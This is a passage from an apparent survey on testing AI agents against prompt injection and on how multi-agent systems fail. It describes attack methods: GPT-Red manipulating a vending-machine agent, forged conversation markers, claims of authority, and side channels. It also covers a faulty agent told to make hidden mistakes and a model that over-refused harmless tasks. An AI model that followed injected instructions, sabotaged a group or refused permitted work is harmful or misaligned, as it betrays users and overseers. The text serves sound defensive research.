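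In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

Wallace and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from feedback, which the results of *BrowseSafe++* could not separate from the effect of extra attempts. They gave an untrained attacking model the same number of queries with and without access to the results of its earlier attempts. The model succeeded in more of the test cases when it could read those results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

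To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers reused scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the defender, did about as well as the human participants on average. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The comparison also uses averages, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red could beat the few skilled participants who found many of the attacks.

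In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulation, then achieved all three attack goals on the real system. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one small business, but it shows that an attack developed on a simulation can work on the real system.

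OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 per cent, and the rate had fallen with each new model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in a replay of the competition's dataset, after the researchers corrected one grading error. The largest reported gain was against attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, with resistance rising from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6.

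A harder test used attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the training. For some of these test sets, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Across all the held-out sets, resistance rose to between just over 50 and 89 per cent. The model had learned to resist more than the specific attacks it was trained on, but many strong attacks still worked.

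These are the developer's own measurements, and Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code for GPT-Red that would let outsiders repeat them. Several of the tests also use GPT-Red to attack a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Success rates in those tests may be low partly because GPT-5.6 has learned to resist this particular attacker, the problem Uesato and colleagues described with image defences. The replay of human attacks avoids this problem, but it uses a fixed list of attacks.

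It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2. A controlled experiment with a smaller model gives better evidence. Defenders trained against a self-play attacker became more resistant to direct injection than those trained against an attacker that didn't learn.

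Wallace and colleagues say robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks. Their tests of GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios leave out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so attacks on a complete product should succeed less often. Some test cases are ambiguous or have faulty labels, which can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100 per cent.

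### Coverage

Many successful attacks may use the same idea. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A developer who counted successes instead of techniques would treat this one technique as 63 separate problems.

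Coverage is the number of distinct attack techniques in a test, not the number of wordings. It matters because a technique that nobody tries can't lower the score. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to disguising the planted text as a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36 per cent. The general attacker could have used this technique too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly.

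Damianakis and Psounis count techniques using PIAtlas, their own catalogue of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It sorts injections by the method used to influence the model, regardless of where the text appears or what the attacker wants. Injections in one class imitate trusted parts of the conversation, while those in another hide the instruction through encoding or a change of language. Others use social pressure or a fictional setting.

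AutoPI, an attacking program, can begin with a known attack. It then uses a language model to write one injection for each sub-technique in the catalogue. If an injection fails, AutoPI calls the model again to diagnose the failure, then tries variants that keep the same sub-technique. In its full setting, it makes up to 529 attempts per scenario and normally stops at the first success.

The coverage score is:

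coverage = techniques with at least one successful injection / techniques in the catalogue

AutoPI succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B with 31 of the 34 techniques, so its coverage was 91 per cent. Further successes with the same techniques would not change this score.

A low score can mean that the attacker tried few techniques or that the agent resisted most of them. Testers should therefore report how many techniques they tried as well as how many worked. AutoPI succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 with only nine techniques, but the full sweep tries every technique in the catalogue, so the low count reflects the model's resistance more than a narrow test.

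AutoPI varies its attacks by working through the catalogue and has no reward for finding new techniques. A trained attacker needs another incentive to vary its attacks, because a reward for success alone encourages it to repeat whatever has already worked. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind attacks Gemini 4 with a system that is rewarded for finding new techniques but not for rewording old ones.

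On AgentDojo, attackers can rank differently by success rate than by coverage. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets. The success rates come from runs that used roughly equal compute, except for the single attempt with the standard attack. The coverage figures come from longer runs for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill.

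| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, full catalogue | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, revising the standard attack only | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |

Over 99 per cent of Climbing the Hill's successful injections included a claim of authority. Its attacker is better for finding out how many scenarios are vulnerable, while AutoPI's full sweep gives more information about which techniques work. AutoPI's two settings show the same trade-off.

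This measure favours AutoPI, which generates attacks from the same catalogue that defines the score. To reduce this bias, three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every attacker's successful texts, and the model was not told which attacker had produced a text or which technique was intended. Damianakis and Psounis also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the catalogue, PIMiner was level with AutoPI in one version and ahead in another. AutoPI's breadth is therefore clearest when measured against this catalogue, and other catalogues would give different scores.

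Coverage also affects how useful the attacks are for training. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment that trained a model on attacks mostly following two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks against that model then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet trained a model on AutoPI's own attacks, so it is unknown whether its broader collection produces a more robust model.

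### Cost and transfer between models

Human attackers are good at finding techniques that nobody has listed, but their results are hard to repeat. A second competition would have different participants, who would know what had worked in the first, so a change in the success rate might reflect the people as much as the models. Prizes came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the Agent Red Teaming competition and $4.60 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The full cost was higher because it also included staff, software and model usage.

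Search programs are easier to repeat and can take little computing time. On AgentDojo, AutoPI used about 0.6 seconds of a graphics processor's time per attempt, and its full run made about 305,000 attempts in roughly 96 processor-hours. Climbing the Hill used about 1.8 seconds per attempt, plus an estimated 78 hours of training. After that training, its first attempt succeeded in 42.6 per cent of scenarios, compared with 10.4 per cent for the standard attack that AutoPI starts with. A trained attacker is therefore a better model of someone who gets only one chance, while a search program is a better model of someone who can practise.

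A trained attacker that works well against one model may not work well against another. Climbing the Hill succeeded in 84.1 per cent of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, but in only five of the 97 against Claude Haiku 5.5, where AutoPI succeeded in six with no training. Success against an open-weight model may therefore be little evidence that an attacker can properly test a stronger one, and a tester should show that the attacker can beat at least one model of similar robustness.

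For individual attacks, Dziemian and colleagues measured the one-way transfer that CAISI noted, from robust models to weaker ones. They replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they had originally beaten, so one recorded success doesn't show that an attack is reliable.

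Whether an attack transfers also depends on who made the model. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so switching to another of that developer's models may not remove a vulnerability. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, some of the attacks GPT-Red found against one defender failed on others because it had adapted them to that defender's weaknesses. Attacks from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

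## Testing whether a defence works

A defence against prompt injection changes how an agent works, so testers run the same tasks with and without the defence. They measure how much less often attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent can no longer complete.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared several defences on AgentDojo using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors, which look for injections in text before the agent reads it. PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, trains the model to resist injections. CaMeL limits what injected text can cause, even if a model believes it. The two columns about attacks average the results of five fixed attacks, with 420 cases each:

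| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

The middle column counts every completed user task, even if the attacker also succeeded, so it is a less strict measure than utility under attack. PromptGuard reduces the attack success rate by 23 percentage points, and the agent completes slightly more tasks than before when nobody attacks. But only the middle column shows that during attacks, the agent completes far fewer tasks with PromptGuard than without it.

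Testers can measure a gain in security only if attacks sometimes succeed without the defence. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with AutoDojo. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence, so its success rate was near zero with every defence. One defence, DRIFT, restricts the agent to actions that fit the user's request. When there was no attack, DRIFT cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent, although it could lower the attack's success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

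### Detectors

A detector is often a small classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does. In He and colleagues' tests, when a detector flagged something, it discarded the whole result, including any data the agent needed for its task.

With PromptGuard, the agent completed the fewest user tasks under an attack that forges the markers between turns of a conversation. The attack succeeded once in 420 cases, but the agent completed the user's task in only 68 of them (16.19 per cent). It completed 134 tasks with no defence and 244 after PIPETTE's training.

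These totals don't show whether PromptGuard helped or hurt overall. With no defence, the agent completed the user's task in 134 runs and the attacker succeeded in 194, but we don't know how many runs were in both groups. The number of secure successes could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 134. It was 67 or 68 with PromptGuard and at least 238 with PIPETTE.

A detector can miss an injection or flag harmless text, so testers should report both error rates. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless results, an agent that reads 20 harmless results per task will lose at least one of them in 18 per cent of its tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰).

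How much a detector reduces task completion also varies between agents. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, each cut the number of tasks completed without an attack by a quarter to a half on every model. He and colleagues found that PIGuard caused no such loss on Qwen3-4B and a loss of 5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer therefore has to measure this effect on the agent that will use the detector.

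Detectors also miss some attacks much more often than others. PromptGuard stopped two of the five fixed attacks completely, but AgentDojo's standard attack still succeeded in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent without a defence.

An adaptive attacker can look for gaps in a defence. Ma and colleagues' attacking program had six rounds to rewrite each injection and received only each version's success rate. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but the rewritten ones succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. The rate was 17 per cent when the user had specified the whole task and 54 per cent when the user had let the content determine the action. In the second case, the attacker can write the injection as ordinary data, so a detector that looks for instructions may not flag it.

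### Training the model

Developers can also train a model on successful attacks, so that it learns to ignore injected instructions while still using the data around them. They then need to test the model with attack techniques that were not in its training.

He and colleagues first tested whether a more successful attacker provides better training data. They ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDyn. Both attackers are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. PISmith succeeded on 385 pairs and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 187 pairs and produced 4,282.

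The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that were new to both. One was the fixed attack with forged markers, and the other two were search programs that could make about 250 attempts per case. The most successful attack on the copy trained with RL-Hammer's injections worked in 11 cases (27.5 per cent), and the most successful attack on the copy trained with PISmith's larger collection worked in 19 (47.5 per cent).

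He and colleagues suggest that PISmith had mostly applied the same few techniques to more tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have incentives to vary their attacks, but these are based on differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such an incentive by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

To test this explanation, the researchers had one language model describe the technique behind each successful injection. They used dictionary learning, a statistical method that finds recurring components, to reduce thousands of descriptions to a few dozen techniques. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these techniques explained unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising after about 50 of its 250 training steps.

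Repetition can explain why PISmith's extra injections added little protection, but it doesn't fully explain why they led to a weaker defence. Chance may have contributed. He and colleagues made the same comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the actions from a run without an attack. PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, by margins of eight, two and one cases, and the better result in the fourth, by one case. The researchers don't claim narrow coverage is the only cause, and they haven't checked the scoring model against human judgement.

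PIPETTE gives the attacker a further reward for finding new techniques:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explained)

Here success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and "explained" is the score for how well the techniques found so far account for the injection. A successful rewording of an old attack with an "explained" score of 0.9 earns 0.1, a successful new technique with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed injection earns nothing. The program updates its list of techniques every 25 steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker gains little by returning to them.

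This attacker found 8,299 successful injections, more than either of the other attackers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on them with the same reinforcement learning as before, the most successful attack worked in 8 of the 40 cases, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the model checks whether the latest tool result tries to redirect the task, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's goal. It earns the main reward only if it completes the user's task and the attacker fails. This one reward can't show which part of a long run went wrong, so PIPETTE also scores each token:

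token score = log(p_ignore / p_follow)

The two probabilities are the model's chances of writing that token if told to ignore the injection and if told to follow it. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. Developers can calculate this score only in training, when they know which text is the injection.

The token score is meant to stop the model from becoming too cautious. When not under attack, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 per cent of tasks before supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's injections and 15 per cent afterwards. After PIPETTE's full training, it completed 41 per cent. Qwen3-4B went from 60 to 63 of 97 tasks, too small a change to count as an improvement.

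He and colleagues also ran the search programs against three models trained with the full method. These are the attack success rates for the stronger program, again on 40 cases:

| Model | Without PIPETTE | With another trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Not tested | 10% |

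The researchers chose these 40 cases because fixed attacks had already succeeded in them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots, and one case changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and no description of PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues' attacker did better against MELON once it had a description of that defence, so a stronger and better-informed attacker might also do better against PIPETTE. PIPETTE also collects its attacks before it trains the defender, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates.

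Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* concludes that a vendor's count of successful attacks is less useful to buyers than the number of distinct techniques tested, the result against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and the share of user tasks the agent still completes.

### Separating instructions from data

Separating an agent's planning from its reading of untrusted text limits what can happen when a model follows injected instructions. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads the untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a system with a short plan to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him when a meeting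 is.

The first model, called the privileged model, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the messages. It writes the whole plan as a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the time. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and stores the messages where the privileged model can't access them. The interpreter then passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address.

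The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a small program called a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message telling assistants to delete the team's files. The message may change the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools, and the plan has no step that deletes anything. The agent can follow only a plan that comes from the user's request and other trusted information, a guarantee that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new branch.

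The attacker could instead trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan would run as written and send the message to the attacker. A policy could block any message to an address taken from the messages the agent read, but it would also block the message to the real Bob. The designer could either make the agent ask the user to confirm the address or accept the risk when the message isn't sensitive. Protection against this type of attack therefore depends on the policies for each tool.

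CaMeL can also make an agent less useful, mainly because the agent has to plan before it sees the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a file refers to another file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent in a group its own CaMeL system reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced utility the most on four of five models.

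It also takes more time. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters or defences that only change the prompt.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, identify several gaps in CaMeL's protection. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't help if someone persuades the user to paste in a malicious prompt. It also doesn't check the text it shows the user. The garden shop's newsletter could still come first in a summary, because the quarantined model writes the summary after reading the newsletter.

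Information can also leak through side channels, which reveal a secret indirectly. If a plan visits a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though every individual call may comply with the policies.

### Testing a guarantee

Testers can estimate how likely a trained model is to follow an injection from a particular attacker with a given budget. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" makes the stronger claim that its defence, CaMeL, rules out some actions whatever the injected text says. A single counterexample would disprove this, but failed attacks can't prove it, so testers also have to check the policies, the software and the reasoning behind the guarantee.

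A count of successful attacks may reveal little about a defence, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' work on groups of agents shows. They gave every agent its own CaMeL system and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of cases on GPT-4.1, 0.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on the other three. On GPT-5.5, no attack had succeeded even without CaMeL, so that result can't show whether the defence works.

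Despite these low rates, the guarantee does not hold for the group. One agent can copy untrusted text into its message to another, whose privileged model treats it as a trusted request. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in every hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their variant, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter prevents the instructions from depending on a tool's output. No attack in the test succeeded against it, but it scored an average of 3.2 percentage points lower on the industrial tasks than separate CaMeL systems.

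These tests ran without any policies, so they don't show whether CaMeL would catch a false address for Bob. A tester can check a policy by calling each tool with arguments from trusted and untrusted sources and confirming that the policy blocks the dangerous calls and allows the legitimate ones.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, automates some checks before the agent uses any tools. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. For example, a security team's rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If CaMeLoT finds a path without approval, it returns that path to the privileged model to repair the plan. It simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans, and it can't find a danger that no rule covers.

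Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. Suppose a plan sets the recipient to Alice and changes it to Bob if an email is urgent. If the email isn't urgent, the recipient remains Alice and can keep its trusted label, even though the email affected the choice. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter, so it has the same flaw.

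A simplified copy of a design may also lose its guarantee. *INFUSE* (2026) tests a "CaMeL-style" check on an agent's commands, without the full interpreter and quarantined model. The check had almost no effect on the attack success rate. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

In He and colleagues' comparison, attacks against CaMeL succeeded in 36 of 2,100 cases, or 1.7 per cent. That rate would be a useful summary for a detector, but with CaMeL a developer should investigate each successful attack, because it could reveal a missing policy, an error in the interpreter, or an attack that changed data without changing the plan.

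### Training or limits outside the model

Researchers disagree about whether training can make successful injections rare enough, or whether only limits outside the model will do.

The strongest evidence for training is how well some recent models resist attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of models without CaMeL, fixed attacks succeeded in 0 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 also often refused harmless tasks, which may have lowered the attack success rate, and the researchers warn that adaptive attacks might still defeat GPT-5.5. *INFUSE* tested two defences that restrict the agent's actions and one trained model, and only the trained model measurably improved security. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red also made GPT-Red's attacks less successful.

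Supporters of training can also cite *Learning to Inject* (2026), which argues that separation designs like CaMeL sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. In its experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, and the paper suggests training models to seek confirmation before sensitive operations. Tallam and Miller caution that people who see too many such requests start to approve them without reading them. They propose that agents read openly available data without asking, ask for confirmation before some changes, and get stronger approval for anything irreversible.

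The main evidence against prompt injection defences is that determined attackers keep beating them. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always succeed against StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two defences that rely on training.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of tests by the company's red team. The agents that the team could exploit usually had the same faults. They answered people who shouldn't have had access, could run arbitrary code, had unrestricted network connections or held passwords and keys in readable form.

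Developers had most often tried to protect agents by telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The red team routinely got past both, often by claiming to be debugging the system or to be an administrator. Judge models also tended to approve ordinary programming commands, such as installing a package, which can run an attacker's code. NVIDIA therefore recommends strict access controls, isolated environments and network limits that the agent can't change.

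NVIDIA gives no success rates, and its examples concern instructions and judges more than models trained specifically against injection. The examples are good evidence against relying on a written warning, but weaker on training. They also suggest that a single limit outside the model may not be enough, since blocking network connections made attacks slower and less reliable, but NVIDIA's team could still get agents to reveal passwords in the chat.

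The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on what a successful attack can do. Suppose training lowers the rate from 2 per cent of attempts to 0.1 per cent. Over 10,000 attempts, the attacker would succeed about 10 times instead of 200. That might be acceptable for an assistant that can only misfile a newsletter, but not for one that can empty a bank account. If the bank limited the agent to one payment of at most $50 per task, those 10 successes would cost no more than $500.

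The choice is hardest when the user wants the agent to decide what to do from what it reads, for example by asking it to complete everything on a shared to-do list. A plan written in advance can't include tasks that the privileged model hasn't seen. A trained model can read the list and act on it, but it has to judge whether each entry came from someone the user would want it to obey.

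## How cooperating agents fail without an outside attacker

A group of agents can fail even when nobody attacks it and every agent has passed its own tests. Suppose five agents prepare a report in turn, and each does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time when its input is correct. If their mistakes are independent and no agent corrects another's, 77 per cent of the reports will be right (0.95⁵). Tests of the individual agents predict that loss. If only 60 per cent of the reports are right, the extra loss comes from how the agents work together, which those tests don't measure.

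Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their guide, published by the Gradient Institute in Australia, is for organisations that control all the agents involved. For example, when a company hires someone, its HR agent may have to coordinate with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay. Reid and colleagues describe six ways such a group can fail. The last column, which is not part of their guide, matches each one to a kind of coordinated-agent failure:

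| Failure mode | What happens | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's unreliable results spread and build up | Breakdown |
| Communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in loops | Breakdown |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know or want | Breakdown |
| Mixed motives | Each agent sensibly pursues its own goal, but the joint result is poor | Breakdown |
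| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Shared error |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them | Shared error |

The list has no separate entry for joint unauthorised action. Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliable agents, which they considered the source of most risks to organisations in 2025.

### Breakdowns between agents

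*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of failure in detailed records of agents at work. The study began with 150 runs from five multi-agent frameworks on programming and mathematics tasks. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. They identified kinds of failure as they read, without a preset list, and continued until they found no new ones.

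Three annotators then labelled small batches of runs separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The result was a list of 14 failure modes in three categories. OpenAI's o1 model used this list to label 1,642 runs from seven frameworks:

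| Category | Share of failures, all 1,642 runs | Share of failures, 30 runs per framework | Most common modes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | 41.8% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | 21.3% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%) |

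These percentages are shares of the failures found, so the 23.5 per cent for verification is not the share of runs in which verification failed. They also depend on the mix of systems tested. Of the 1,642 runs, 760 came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that organise agents like a software company.

One run shows how a group of agents can lose information. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the instructions that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it asked the supervisor for the right details without mentioning the instructions. The supervisor didn't ask what the phone agent had read, and the agents kept failing to log in.

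Roles sometimes conflicted in ChatDev, where the agent acting as chief product officer would end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent. ChatDev also produced a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but failed when it ran because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a check of the task's overall goal raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks by 15.6 per cent.

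Neither change involved a new model, which supports Cemri and colleagues' argument that many failures come from the design of the group. The shares in the table are weaker evidence for this, because an agent working alone can also repeat a step or act against its own reasoning. Testers need to give the same tasks to a single agent to find out which failures the group adds. The labels also contain errors, since o1 missed 23 per cent of the failures that human experts found, and about 17 per cent of the failures it reported were not on the experts' list.

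Later work shows that Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 failure modes leaves out many problems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures, many of them from software projects on GitHub, into 65 types. Of the GitHub failures, 63 per cent were of types missing from the earlier list, although that list divides coordination failures more finely than the new one does. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the list comes from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that work for different people and keep private information can fail in other ways. For example, an agent that reveals everything to its teammates may be betraying its own user.

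### Measuring a breakdown

To measure a breakdown, a tester can compare the group's success rate with what its members' separate results would predict. The tester gives each agent a correct input, prepared by hand, and records how often it does its own part correctly. The whole group then does the same tasks from start to finish:

coordination ratio = S_group / (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n)

Here S_group is the group's success rate and s₁ to s_n are the separate success rates of its n members. In the report example, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.77 = 0.78. A group whose members correct each other's mistakes can score above 1. The ratio is not an established metric, and it suits only tasks in which every part must be right.

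The ratio can show that something is going wrong between the agents, but not where. To check for lost information, testers can put ten conditions in the user's request and count how many reach the final agent. If each handover preserves 98 per cent of them, about 90 per cent survive five handovers (0.98⁵). Testers can also classify failed handovers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a scheme with four kinds: missing data, a reference that changes meaning, a corrupted message and a receiver that cannot do its part.

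Testers should report each category of failure separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another. On the same programming tasks, Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and in coordination between agents, but 1.56 times as many in verification.

### Replacing one member with a faulty agent

Fault injection, which tests a single agent by breaking its tools, can also test a group by making one member unreliable. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three group structures in this way. In a linear group, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical group, a higher-level agent oversees others that discuss the task.

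The researchers used two existing systems for each structure, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were writing code, answering trick arithmetic questions, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. In each test they made one agent faulty without the others knowing. One method, AutoTransform, rewrites the agent's standing instructions so that it makes mistakes that are hard to notice. The other, AutoInject, changes the agent's messages before they reach the others. By default, it puts errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message.

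With a faulty agent, average performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical groups, 10.5 per cent in flat ones and 23.7 per cent in linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both methods. Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchical groups did better because a higher-level agent receives several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one.

The difference between the linear and hierarchical groups may come partly from having a second agent do the same work, rather than from the hierarchy itself. In the linear groups, the faulty agent wrote the code or answer, whereas in one of the hierarchical systems it was one of two debaters. Testing a linear group with two coders would help separate these effects.

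The damage also depended on the task. Performance fell by 22.6 per cent for code but only 4.7 per cent for translation, where a small error does less harm. A more capable model can do more damage as the faulty member. AutoTransform reduced the performance of GPT-3.5 groups by 11.4 per cent and GPT-4o groups by 18.2 per cent, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make hidden mistakes.

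The robustness ratio also applies to these tests. If a group completes 80 of 100 tasks with sound members and 60 with a faulty coder, its ratio for that fault is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The evaluator should make each member faulty in turn and report the lowest ratio as well as the average. If the ratio is 0.95 with a faulty tester and 0.40 with a faulty orchestrator, the group depends heavily on its orchestrator. Huang and colleagues made only one chosen member of each system faulty, so their results don't show which member matters most.

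The researchers also tried two defences. The Challenger method lets every agent question the messages it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. Together, the defences recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems, which the researchers chose for this test.

The models are now old, and the study does not cover larger groups or several faulty members at once. The 2026 survey describes AEGIS, a newer method that injects specific kinds of errors to generate many failed runs with known causes. Researchers can use these runs to test whether a monitoring program identifies the right agent and error, and whether the group completes its task.

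### Errors that several agents share

An inspector can catch an injected error because it didn't make that error itself, but it may be worse at catching a mistake that comes from a gap in its own training.

Suppose three agents review code and each misses 10 per cent of the faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³), or once in 1,000 faults. Now suppose that 5 per cent of faults are invisible to all of them. Each reviewer still misses 10 per cent overall, so it misses about 5.3 per cent of the visible faults (0.05 / 0.95). The joint miss rate is:

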